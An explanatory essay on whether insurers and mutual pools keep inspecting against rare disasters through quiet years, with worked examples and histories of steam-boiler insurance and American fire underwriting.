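# Insurers and Mutual Pools as Permanent Monitors of Rare Disasters

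## Why an insurer might keep inspecting when nothing goes wrong

An insurer has a reason to keep looking out for disasters it would have to pay for. Some insurers send engineers to inspect the boilers, factories and power plants they cover, and they raise the price or withdraw the cover when an owner will not fix the problems the engineers find. A few have done this for more than a century, through long stretches with hardly an accident. Scholars disagree about how much good it does.

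Having insurers keep inspecting is attractive because other people tend to stop looking when nothing goes wrong. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five American refineries. One member, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors, presented the findings to Congress. In *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman (2007) repeated the panel's warning that years without an accident do not show that all is well and can breed complacency until people "forget to be afraid". BP's managers had seen injury rates improve and took this as a sign that the refineries were safe. But those rates mostly track slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a plant will explode.

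The Texas City refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004, so it is not a clean case of a quiet spell, but the figure its managers watched showed little sign of trouble. After its own investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted regulators to make refinery and chemical companies assess how budget cuts affect safety.

Budgets can shrink even after a disaster that everyone remembers. Spending on research into tests, drugs and vaccines for future pandemics fell through 2024, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical Risk Is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*, and large cuts to health and research budgets followed in 2025. By May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group that tracks readiness for epidemics, had concluded in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that a decade of investment had not kept pace with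 the risk.

The psychologist James Reason, in *Achieving a safe culture*, explains the drift with the organisational theorist Karl Weick's idea that safety is a "dynamic non-event". Safety takes constant work, but the result is hard to notice because nothing happens. People who see nothing go wrong conclude that nothing will if they carry on as before. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who sat on the BP panel, makes a similar point in ISHN's trade newsletter article *Complacency*, saying that the longer a safety programme succeeds, the less it seems to matter.

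An insurer might be different, because it has promised in writing to pay for the accident that everyone else has stopped thinking about.

### How insurance works

The insured pays a premium for cover, usually each year. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. A factory owner with a $1 million limit who suffers $1.5 million in fire damage gets $1 million and bears the remaining $500,000. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss, such as damage from war, from the cover.

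Insurers judge their business by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. An insurer that collects $10 million and pays out $6 million has a loss ratio of 60%, and the remaining $4 million has to cover staff, inspectors and profit. A low ratio may mean that the customers are careful, or that the insurer was lucky or charged a lot. Insurers also buy insurance themselves, called reinsurance. An insurer facing a possible $50 million claim might cover the first $10 million itself and pay a reinsurer to cover the rest, which leaves it with less to gain from preventing the worst fires.

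Investors own a stock insurer and keep its profits. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, so they get back what it saves on claims. An insurance pool is a group of insurers that jointly cover a risk too large for any one of them, as American Nuclear Insurers does for power plants. A captive is an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the corporate group bears its own losses, and the captive's inspectors answer to the owners of whatever they inspect.

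Cover also differs by whose loss it pays for. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss, such as a burnt warehouse. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to other people, such as neighbours whose houses also burned, so a liability insurer's stake depends on the law. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they were not careless, so the insurer pays for more accidents than it would if only careless people had to pay.

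Economists have traditionally thought that insurance makes accidents more likely. They call the effect moral hazard: the weakening of care that follows when someone else will pay for the loss. A warehouse owner with full cover has less reason to buy sprinklers. Insurers push back by leaving the first part of each loss with the customer, by charging careless customers more, by inspecting, and by refusing claims from customers who lied or broke the terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls what remains after subtracting the harm added by moral hazard from the harm these efforts prevent the net regulatory effect. It can be negative. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has some stake in its being positive.)

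The last idea explains why insurance might improve on the threat of a lawsuit. A person or company is judgment-proof when too poor to pay for the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of damage. A $100,000 judgment is no worse for this person than a $30,000 one, since either takes everything. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the harm. Someone who owns only y and is indifferent to risk minimises x + p(x)y instead.

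Suppose a $400 precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. It would prevent $500 of expected harm, so it is worth buying, but the person with $30,000 would save only $150 and so wouldn't buy it. Shavell applies the same reasoning to an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage.

Insurance could correct this, because a premium that reflects the full $100,000 makes carelessness cost money every year, not only after an accident. But people who are judgment-proof, meaning they own too little to pay the full damages, have little reason to buy it. For someone with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward harm they would never have had to pay for.

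### The argument in eight premises

The case for insurers as permanent watchers is a chain, and someone who accepts it has to accept all of the following.

1. **The insurer pays for the accident, so inspecting pays.** Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the article, they give the basic reason: once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every covered loss that does not happen. Hartford Steam Boiler, which has insured and inspected boilers since the nineteenth century, is the classic example.

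2. **It keeps enough of what inspection saves, even among rivals.** Competition cuts both ways here. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can charge less and win customers. But after it has made a customer safer, as Trout points out, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without having spent anything on safety.

3. **It can judge danger without accidents to count.** Most insurers set prices from past claims. Where there are almost none, they have to work out how an accident would come about and how likely each step is, which costs more and leaves more room for error.

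4. **The insured let themselves be watched and act on what is found.** An insurer can check cheaply whether a safety device is in place. In Shavell's example it cannot easily tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, and there the cover may simply make the utility less careful.

5. **The result is less harm, and not merely smaller claims.** A liability insurer saves money when its customer hurts fewer people. It also saves money when the victims cannot prove anything. Trout regards this as the worst way for the arrangement to fail, and cites research on cyber insurers who hire lawyers to keep damaging information out of sight after a breach.

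6. **Its attention lasts through quiet years.** An insurer's managers are people too, and they also see nothing when nothing happens. They have budgets to cut. When insurers compete hard for business and prices fall, inspection is one of the costs they can trim.

7. **Those who create the danger hold cover.** The judgment-proof tend not to buy it, which is why some writers want the law to require it, most recently of companies that build the most capable AI models. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot, so this premise leans heavily on the fourth.

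8. **The loss is one it can pay.** Beyond its own capital and reinsurance an insurer is as judgment-proof as anybody else. Insurers know this, and commonly write limits and exclusions that keep the largest losses out of the policy. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent a loss that it has excluded.

The argument fails in any industry where even one of its eight premises is thoroughly false. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. That estimate is too crude, because the premises are matters of degree and tend to hold or fail together. For example, an industry that owns its own mutual probably gives its inspectors better access and also keeps the savings from their work.

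### Ten thousand machines

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 machines, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of an accident costing $1 million. An annual inspection costs $200 per machine and halves that chance.

Without inspection, the insurer should expect ten accidents a year and $10 million in claims. Spending $2 million on inspectors should cut that to five accidents and $5 million in claims, leaving the insurer $3 million ahead.

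The insurer can share that gain with its customers. An insurer that does not inspect needs at least $1,000 per machine to pay claims. One that inspects needs $700, so it can charge $800, undercut the other and still have $1 million a year for its remaining costs and profit. Competition therefore favours the insurer that inspects. But if owners learn enough from one inspection to keep their machines safe the following year, a rival could cover those machines at an expected cost of $500 each, charge $650 and take the customers, even though the first insurer paid for the inspection.

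If the underlying danger falls tenfold, perhaps because manufacturers have switched to better steel, there would be one $1 million accident a year without inspection. Inspection would still halve the chance of an accident, but that would save only $0.5 million a year, and the inspectors would still cost $2 million, so inspection would no longer pay for itself. It breaks even when the uninspected danger is 1 in 2,500 a year, because halving that chance saves $200 per machine, the same as the cost of inspecting it.

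An insurer that stops inspecting at this point is doing nothing wrong, provided the $1 million is the whole harm. If an accident also does damage the insurer doesn't have to pay for, the insurer will stop too early. The argument is only that insurers inspect for as long as the danger justifies the cost, which requires them to know how large the danger is.

### What a good claims record hides

The insurer whose machines have become ten times safer, and which still inspects them, sees one accident every two years. A second, hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 machines that are as dangerous as ever and would have ten accidents a year without inspection. Its inspectors have improved and now prevent 95% of accidents instead of half, so it also sees one every two years. The two insurers pay the same claims, and if they charge the same premiums, they report the same loss ratio.

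Dismissing its inspectors would save either insurer $2 million a year, but it would add $0.5 million in claims for the first and $9.5 million for the second. Managers can't tell from the accounts which insurer they are running. The claims show only how often inspected machines fail, which is how often they would fail without inspection multiplied by the share of those failures that inspectors miss. Managers know neither number. If neglected machines take some years to deteriorate, the second insurer's accounts will even look excellent for a while after it stops inspecting.

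In principle, the insurer could find out by picking 1,000 machines at random and leaving them uninspected. The first insurer should then expect one accident among them every ten years, and the second should expect one every year. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of a rule that also applies to machines: after n cases without a bad event, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. (If the risk per case is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.) Three years without an accident among the 1,000 uninspected machines gives 3,000 machine-years and an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, which is the old danger, so the insurer would have to wait longer to rule out the bad case.

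The test is feasible with 10,000 similar machines. An insurer of 60 large industrial plants would collect only 1,200 plant-years in two decades, and even if no disasters occurred, that record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in 400 per plant, or roughly one disaster every seven years across the 60 plants. The insurer could also hardly leave a few randomly chosen plants uninspected to test whether inspections prevent explosions.

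An insurer with few claims to learn from has to rely on what its inspectors find. A cracked plate or a disconnected alarm is evidence of danger even if no claim follows, and James Reason recommends gathering the right kinds of data wherever accidents are too rare to keep people wary. If managers cancel inspections because claims are low, they lose the reports that could have shown them they were wrong.

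## Boiler insurers: inspection joined to a promise to pay

Steam boilers are a good test of whether paying for accidents makes an insurer inspect, because people inspected them first without insurance and then with it. A boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel to build up steam pressure. If corrosion has thinned the plates, or the safety valve that should release excess steam is stuck, the vessel can burst with enough force to bring down a factory.

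Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. By the 1840s Britain had thousands of boilers working at more than 30, many of them run by people who didn't know what the pressure was. Bartrip's independent history, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes users who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in complete charge of boilers with at least four storeys of workers above him. Britain recorded 104 explosions in the 1840s. In the 1860s it recorded 483, which killed 710 people. Some of the increase came from better records and the wider use of steam.

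### Inspection without insurance

In Manchester the engineer William Fairbairn persuaded factory owners to hire inspectors jointly. Their association, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, started in January 1855 with 271 members out of 635 people invited. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. An inspector examined the boilers, sent the owner a report and filed a copy. The owner could ignore the report, and the association paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst.

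Some owners did not join the association because they wanted insurance as well as inspection. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, also in Manchester, began to sell the two together, and other firms followed. The association's committee objected that insurance "would induce a carelessness" that ought to be punished. But the association was losing business, and in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded, an arrangement Bartrip calls insurance in all but name.

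The British companies provide one small but direct piece of evidence that money at stake makes an insurer look harder. Steam users often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get a cheap inspection. When so little was at risk, the insurer sometimes didn't think it worthwhile to inspect. (The evidence is a complaint in a Bradford newspaper of 1879, so it's hard to know how common this was.)

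Insuring a boiler gave these companies little power to stop its use. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that his firm could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. Some owners had kept running boilers the company had rejected, a few with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for an internal inspection. If they refused, the company had to drop them as customers or inspect only the outside.

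### Hartford sells both at once

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, sold inspection and insurance together from its founding in Connecticut in 1866. According to the company's own *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* (2016), the idea came from a club of young businessmen who met to discuss science. In the 1850s, American boilers exploded almost once every four days, and most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. The club concluded that boilers burst when the pressure inside exceeded what the metal could bear, and that better materials and regular inspection would therefore prevent explosions.

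Insurance would give someone a reason to inspect, and it would also guarantee the quality of the inspection. An owner can't easily tell a thorough inspector from a lazy one, but a company that pays when its inspector is wrong has some reason to hire thorough ones.

The founders set prices partly from the meagre experience of the English firms and largely by judgment, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper that marked the company's fiftieth year. They charged 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. An owner paid $40 a year to insure two boilers, run at a pressure of 80 pounds, for $750 each and the machinery and buildings for $2,500.

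Hartford's inspectors made 180 visits in February 1869, according to the company's report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. They examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside, and tested 18 with water pressure. They found 226 defects and judged 26 of them dangerous, including fractured and burned plates, corrosion, faulty pressure gauges and overloaded safety valves. One inspector broke a hole in a corroded plate by tapping it with a hammer. Hartford said it found many similar cases in places where the law required an annual inspection, because those laws required only the water-pressure test, which does not reveal corrosion or scale.

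Hartford would not insure a defective boiler until the owner had repaired it. In one month it condemned four boilers as beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them. Of the about 2,500 boilers under its care, one in Providence suffered slight damage. An inspector went there at once, and Hartford paid for the repairs.

By the 1940s American insurers had a stronger sanction than the British firms had in 1870. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* describes a standard clause that let any representative of the insurer suspend cover immediately, by written notice, on finding a dangerous condition. The insurer refunded the premium for the period of the suspension. The owner could presumably still run the boiler, but would have to pay for any accident.

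### From Hartford's rules to state law

Hartford also tried to change how manufacturers built boilers. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a history of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, dates the company's "Hartford Standards" to 1888, when the company was 22 years old. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association then adopted them under another name. HSB says that the standards quickly became the specifications for design, manufacture and maintenance, but given Brennan's date, that can't have happened in the company's first two decades.

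State law followed a disaster on 10 March 1905, when a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. One of Hartford's managers told the investigation that he had found no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015). If he was right, more inspection would not have prevented the explosion, and only better rules for building boilers could have.

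Massachusetts passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907, and its new Board of Boiler Rules published detailed requirements in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 and published the first national code, known as the 1914 edition, in 1915. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law, as ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts.

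Hartford's rules probably reached the ASME code through the manufacturers. Edward Meier, the ASME president who proposed the code, ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association that had adopted the Hartford Standards. But the code committee's chairman had sat on the Massachusetts board, and manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies all contributed to the committee's work. When California wrote its own boiler orders, which took effect in 1916, a Hartford representative sat on a committee that also included representatives of a boiler maker, an oil company and two unions.

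### Where the premium went

Fitch reckoned in 1916 that inspection took about half of all premium income, and gave a formula for a fair price that makes the reason plain. For N boilers and M thousand dollars of cover, the premium was

25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

The first two terms paid for inspectors and overheads, with L adjusting for the cost of travel in different districts, and the last two paid for accidents. An owner with one boiler and $5,000 of cover would therefore pay $25 plus L for inspection and overheads, and $10.50 for accidents. Sending an inspector costs about the same whether the boiler is insured for a little or a lot.

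Smith's figures are the most detailed. From 1937 to 1941, stock insurers operating in New York earned $38.2 million in boiler premiums nationwide. They spent 41.3% of it on inspection and 12.3% on claims, or about $3.40 on inspection for every dollar of claims. They spent another 30.3% on selling policies and had a net loss equal to 1.3% of premiums. They spent more on inspecting boilers and machinery than on inspecting workplaces for workers' compensation, a business with more than twelve times the premiums.

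The same companies also insured machines such as turbines and electric motors, spending 18.1% of those premiums on inspection and 27.2% on claims. The boiler figures combine types that differ widely. In the table, claims are for 1936 to 1940 and inspection is the average for 1939 and 1940.

| Type of cover | Claims per 1,000 boilers a year | Claims, % of premium | Inspection, % of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
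| Low-pressure steel boilers | 1.3 | 2.2 | 60.4 |
| High-pressure fire-tube boilers | 2.8 | 7.0 | 53.4 |
| Largest high-pressure water-tube boilers | 29.6 | 13.7 | 19.9 |
| Cast-iron boilers, explosion | 0.9 | 1.9 | 47.4 |
| Cast-iron boilers, cracking | 40.1 | 31.1 | 0.0 |

(In a fire-tube boiler hot gas runs through tubes surrounded by water. In a water-tube boiler the water is in the tubes.)

Insurers spent the largest share of the premium on inspecting low-pressure steel boilers, which almost never produced a claim. They allocated no inspection costs to cracking coverage, which produced the most claims, presumably because inspectors were already visiting those boilers to prevent explosions.

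The pattern lasted at least into the late 1950s. In *Current Ratemaking Procedures in Boiler and Machinery Insurance*, Brannigan reports that inspection took 32.4% of the premium and claims took 26.9% from 1956 to 1958, for boilers and machinery together. Smith's figures, combined the same way, give about 34% and 17%. The comparison is rough because Brannigan leaves out the part of any claim above $25,000 and some of the inspectors' travel, but inspection took about a third of the premium in both periods.

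There is no equally good figure for today. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination* shows that Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), which the German reinsurer Munich Re has owned since 2009, earned $1.51 billion in premiums in 2022 and incurred losses of $425 million, or 28% of premiums. But those accounts include newer business such as cyber insurance and do not list inspection separately. HSB says it employs more than 1,200 engineers, inspectors and technical staff.

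### Why the inspectors kept coming

With claims at 12.3% of premium and inspection at 41.3%, inspection paid for itself through lower claims only if claims would otherwise have been at least 53.6% of premium. Inspectors would have had to prevent 77% of all losses, and 96% of losses on low-pressure steel boilers. These figures therefore don't prove that an insurer will spend almost anything to avoid a claim.

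Fitch reprints a count from the *Locomotive*, Hartford's magazine, of 178,992 boiler defects found in 1915, 22,077 of them dangerous. If one in a hundred of the dangerous defects would otherwise have caused an explosion, the inspectors prevented about 220 explosions that year. But nobody knows the real fraction, and Hartford, which counted the defects, had a commercial interest in making its inspections look valuable.

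Fitch also warned, without giving figures, that any serious attempt to save on inspection risked a much larger proportional rise in claims. Smith's tables allow a rough test of this. Spending on boiler inspection fell from about $3.3 million in 1938 to $3.1 million in 1941, while claims rose from $0.8 million to $1.2 million. But many factories were running around the clock by 1941, and Smith expected the extra strain and the rising cost of repairs to push claims up anyway.

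Hartford's own financial stake clearly matters to how it does business now. It reinsures equipment breakdown risk for more than 390 other insurers, generally taking 100% of each risk up to an agreed amount, and it stays involved in inspections. The company that sends the inspectors therefore still pays most of the claims, though it buys some cover of its own against catastrophes.

But customers also wanted the inspection for its own sake. Manchester's members paid for it for nine years without any cover, and the £100 policies were a way to buy it cheaply. Fitch thought a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being paid for one, and Hartford still sells inspections to people who don't buy a policy. To that extent the 41.3% is the price of a service, and it is weak evidence of how much the insurer fears a claim.

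An insurer that can pass on the cost of its inspectors has less reason to dismiss them when claims are low. Smith's rates set aside 49% of the premium for claims and inspection together, so a rise in the cost of inspection pushed up the price just as a rise in claims would. When the insurers reviewed their rates for 1942, their formula called for charging 49% more for low-pressure steel boilers, almost entirely to pay for inspectors, though they settled for a smaller increase. Most stock companies also took their rates from a shared manual, which probably made it harder for a rival to skip inspections and undercut the others.

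The law gave owners another reason to want an inspector. Brannigan reports that by the 1960s most states and some cities required certificates from licensed inspectors for certain boilers, and that insurers' inspectors were generally licensed. AIG's *Equipment Breakdown Coverage Inspection Information* (2022) tells policyholders that most authorities charge for the inspection and the certificate, and that Hartford will do the inspection at no additional cost. Owners who must have an inspection anyway will prefer an insurer that includes one, so an insurer that stopped inspecting would lose those customers even if there had been few explosions.

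The order of events helps separate these causes. Legal requirements can't explain why Hartford began, since its inspectors were already doing more than the law required in 1869. Nor can they explain why half of premium was spent on inspection in 1916, when the ASME code was only a year old. By the late 1930s, though, claims on the safest boilers were about 2% of premium, so fear of those claims alone is unlikely to have kept inspectors at work. Customer demand, some of it created by law, was probably much of the reason these boilers were still inspected.

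The insurer's stake was also much smaller than the harm. Until a few years before 1916, underwriters considered about $5,000 the proper average cover for one boiler, but the Brockton explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property. Smith's standard policy paid first for the owner's property and then for other people's. Cover for injuries was optional, was paid from whatever remained of the limit, and excluded workers' compensation. Over five years, insurers paid only about $34,000 under this cover. They were mainly protecting buildings and machinery, and workers benefited because the same inspections also made them safer.

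### How much of the fall insurers can claim

Britain recorded 66 explosions and 82 deaths in 1870, and 38 explosions and 33 deaths in 1885. Witnesses to the parliamentary committee put the number of boilers in 1870 at between 100,000 and 200,000, which makes the yearly chance of a recorded explosion between about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 3,000 for each boiler. The risk may have been lower, because Bottomley, in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that steam power was more widespread than historians had thought. Explosions fell by 42% between 1870 and 1885, and since the use of boilers grew greatly over that time, the risk per boiler must have fallen by more.

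Insurers can take only part of the credit. An insurance company's official estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection in 1870, less than 20% of even the lowest estimate of all boilers in use. If those boilers were as dangerous as the rest, preventing every explosion among them would have cut explosions nationally by less than a fifth. They were probably already safer, since the firms that paid for inspection tended to be careful. Bartrip finds that inspected boilers had good safety records, but that private inspection never controlled explosions nationally because it was voluntary.

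Boilers improved over the same years. Makers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and drilling and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Bartrip also mentions better medical care, better-educated managers and workers, and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, which made it easier for injured workers to claim. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

Bartrip thinks the Manchester association's inspections almost certainly delayed action by the state, so compulsory inspection might have caught some of the boilers that exploded in the meantime. Fairbairn had founded the association partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". When a bill for compulsory inspection came before Parliament in 1869, board members of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against it, and its sponsors withdrew it. The chairman of the parliamentary committee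 that later rejected compulsory inspection also sat on the Manchester association's committee. More bills failed in the 1880s, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them. An act of 1882 provided only for the reporting and investigation of explosions.

The American evidence is thinner. One explosion every four days in the 1850s would be about 90 a year. In 1880, 14 years after its founding, Hartford counted 170 explosions, with 259 people killed and 555 injured, as reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The total had nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that Hartford's inspections failed, because the country surely had far more boilers by then and Hartford was keeping better records. Still, the company's early growth didn't visibly reduce the number of explosions nationwide. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had the most explosions,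 and Fitch, writing decades later, attributed their high accident rate partly to poor care.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from railway locomotives, whose boilers exploded often and were mostly uninsured. A few years before 1916, the federal Interstate Commerce Commission began requiring its approval for their design, construction and inspection, and within a year or two Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions. That is too short a period to prove much, but inspection seems to have worked here because the government required it, with hardly any insurer involved.

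## Fire underwriters: safety standards shared by competing insurers

When a Hartford inspector made an owner replace a cracked plate, Hartford got most of the benefit, at least until the owner changed insurers. The benefits of research are harder for one insurer to keep. If a fire insurer paid engineers to find out why buildings burn and then wrote a better building code, claims would fall for every company that insured buildings built under the code, including rivals that employed no engineers. Premise 2, that an insurer keeps enough of what its efforts save, looks weakest here.

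Suppose a research programme costs $100,000 and would cut the industry's fire claims by $1 million. An insurer with 5% of the market would save only $50,000, so it wouldn't pay for the programme on its own. In general, if a programme costs C and saves all insurers together B, an insurer with market share s gains by paying the whole cost only if sB is greater than C. If the insurers split the cost by market share, each pays sC and saves sB, so each gains whenever B is greater than C.

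Splitting the bill leaves another difficulty. When claims fall for every insurer and they compete on price, premiums fall too, and the customers end up with the saving. Some insurers concluded that prevention was none of their business. Brearley (1916), in *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, a friendly history of the American fire insurers' trade body, quotes an insurance journal of 1880 which held that the underwriter's object was "to insure against a danger which exists, and not against one which is prevented". (Underwriters decide which risks to insure and at what price.)

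### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his mill safer and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners set up a mutual insurer, the forerunner of FM, that admitted only well-protected factories and returned unspent premiums. According to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, one small company could not bear the loss of an entire factory, so Allen formed another in 1848. More followed around New England, and together they became known as the Factory Mutuals.

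The mill owners kept what prevention saved, and the companies split the insurance on large mills instead of competing for it. Edward Atkinson, president of the Boston company, described how they worked in a chapter reprinted by Zartman (1909), in *Yale Readings in Insurance*. The early mutuals charged three-quarters of the ordinary stock insurers' listed prices. In its first two years the Boston company collected about $33,000 for $3.3 million of cover, for which stock insurers would have charged about $44,000. Members had to pay more if losses ran high, but none of the associated companies asked them to between 1850 and 1900.

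The stock companies did much worse than the mutuals. By the trade body's own figures, they collected $4.29 billion in premiums from 1860 to 1906, while their claims, expenses and added liabilities came to $4.37 billion. They lost about $80 million before any income from investments, and the San Francisco fire of 1906 accounts for all of it. But the mutuals chose the best mills and stayed out of crowded city districts, where, as Atkinson pointed out, a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour. So a good part of the difference comes from which buildings each side insured.

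Atkinson's changes are better evidence that the mutuals also made mills safer. When he took charge in 1878, each mill had about one inspection a year, usually a few weeks before its policy expired. He arranged quarterly inspections, and the companies shared the cost. He also sorted past losses by type of factory, using ten classes, and found that claims had taken over 60% of premiums in one class and 10% in another. He therefore raised prices and demanded better protection in the classes that lost most.

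Atkinson also studied lubricating oils. Overheated bearings had started many serious fires, and he found that one oil lost 24% of its weight to evaporation in ten hours at 140°F, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. He told the makers of such oils that he would warn all his members against them. When they threatened to sue, he urged them to go ahead because he wanted the facts published. A year later, he needed some of the volatile oil for an experiment and could not find it on the market. Every insurer of a cotton mill benefited, including rivals that had paid nothing for the research. The work was still worthwhile for the mutuals, partly because several members saved more on oil over the next two years than they spent on insurance.

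Some of Atkinson's fellow insurers were sceptical of automatic sprinklers and two opposed them outright, but he insisted on making them a condition of cover. More than half the mills had them within ten years and nearly all within twenty. Another chapter in Zartman records 8,942 fires over more than twelve years in buildings with sprinklers. The sprinklers put out 65% of the fires unaided and were practically useless in 5%. Nearly half the failures happened because someone had shut off the water or the system was defective or incomplete, all of which an inspector can find.

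Competition spread the use of sprinklers, because the mutuals that had paid for them were winning the best customers. In 1896 engineers who worked for stock insurers, impressed by what the mutuals had done, formed the National Fire Protection Association, and its first standard covered sprinklers.

### Price agreements that kept collapsing

Ordinary fire insurers covered whole cities, and a city might burn once or twice in a generation. The historian Baranoff explains that competition pushed premiums down to what a typical year cost, leaving too little for the year when the city burned. A fire in New York in 1835 bankrupted 23 of the 26 local fire insurers.

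In 1866, 75 companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters to set uniform prices. Its members voted for the agreed rates, then secretly told their agents to ignore them. One survivor told Brearley of a father and son who worked in the same room. The father, whose company belonged to the Board, took the orders and passed them to the son, whose company did not. By 1870 the Board had given up on uniform prices.

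In October 1871 fire destroyed much of Chicago and bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 fire insurers that did business there. Chicago's policyholders recovered only about 40% of what their insurers owed them. A fire in Boston the following year ruined another 32 companies. The surviving insurers agreed to raise prices by 30% in smaller towns and 50% in larger cities, and this time the agreement held for a while. In 1874 the companies paid dividends of almost 13% on their capital, and these profits attracted about a hundred new insurers, which undercut them. Even Brearley, who had the Board's full cooperation, concedes that its prices were excessive. Forty companies left or lost their membership around the winter of 1875–76. In 1877 the Board cut its yearly budget from $113,000 to $15,000 and left pricing to local boards of agents.

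Baranoff's explanation of why these local boards lasted bears on premise 2. To avoid ruin in a large fire, insurers rarely risked more than $10,000 on a property or even a city block. Twenty or more companies might each cover $1,000 or $2,000 of a single commercial building. An agent who undercut the others could lose the business they shared with him. The boards inspected buildings and collected data that no single company could afford to collect. Some boards charged owners more for defects such as missing fire doors.

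An insurer with $2,000 at stake in a building had little reason to send its own inspector, just as British boiler insurers sometimes didn't inspect for a £100 policy. A joint inspection made sense, and because every company charged the same price afterwards, no rival could skip the cost of inspecting and undercut the others. But this was a cartel, and customers paid more because of it. The price-fixing and the safety work seem to have helped each other. The National Board's general agent reported in 1874 that fifteen months of good rates had improved towns' water supplies and fire departments more than any earlier period of that length. He was defending his employer's prices, so his report is weak evidence by itself.

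### How a town's defences change its residents' premiums

The Board first tried threatening a whole city. In June 1874, less than three years after the great fire, it sent two men to inspect Chicago. They found firemen asleep on the pavement outside their engine houses, huge stacks of timber beside railway lines, and building laws that nobody enforced. The Board demanded a better fire department, a stricter building law and more water. When the city did not comply, the Board recommended that its members stop insuring there from October. They did, as did some companies outside the Board. A citizens' committee took charge, and by late November the Board's visitors had seen enough progress for the Board to lift the ban.

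Insurers could also use prices to reward a town. In the 1870s the Board removed a 20% surcharge in Rochester, New York, but only for buildings that the city's new waterworks protected.

After fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in Baltimore in February 1904, the Board began inspecting cities systematically. A team of engineers would write to the mayor, rent an office and stay about four weeks in a city of 100,000. They traced the water supply from its source to the hydrants. They opened four or five neighbouring hydrants at once, as firefighters might need to, because hydrants that work well singly may lose pressure when they share a main. They ran the fire engines at full speed, looked at building construction, and sent their recommendations to city officials, insurers and the local press.

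By May 1906 the engineers had studied 55 cities at a cost of $183,635, and 42 of those cities had together spent more than $37 million on fire protection. Brearley credits the inspections with this spending. The Baltimore fire must have frightened some of the cities into spending anyway, but the inspections cost so little that they would have been worthwhile if they caused even a few per cent of the total.

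San Francisco was not among the 42. In October 1905 the engineers reported that it had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". Six months later an earthquake started fires across the city and broke the water mains, and the fires destroyed about 25,000 buildings. Insurers had good information about the danger but still faced about $220 million in claims. The Board had pulled its members out of Chicago in 1874, but by 1905 it had given up its power over them and could only advise. In six months an insurer could have reduced its own exposure, but even a determined one could hardly have got the city rebuilt.

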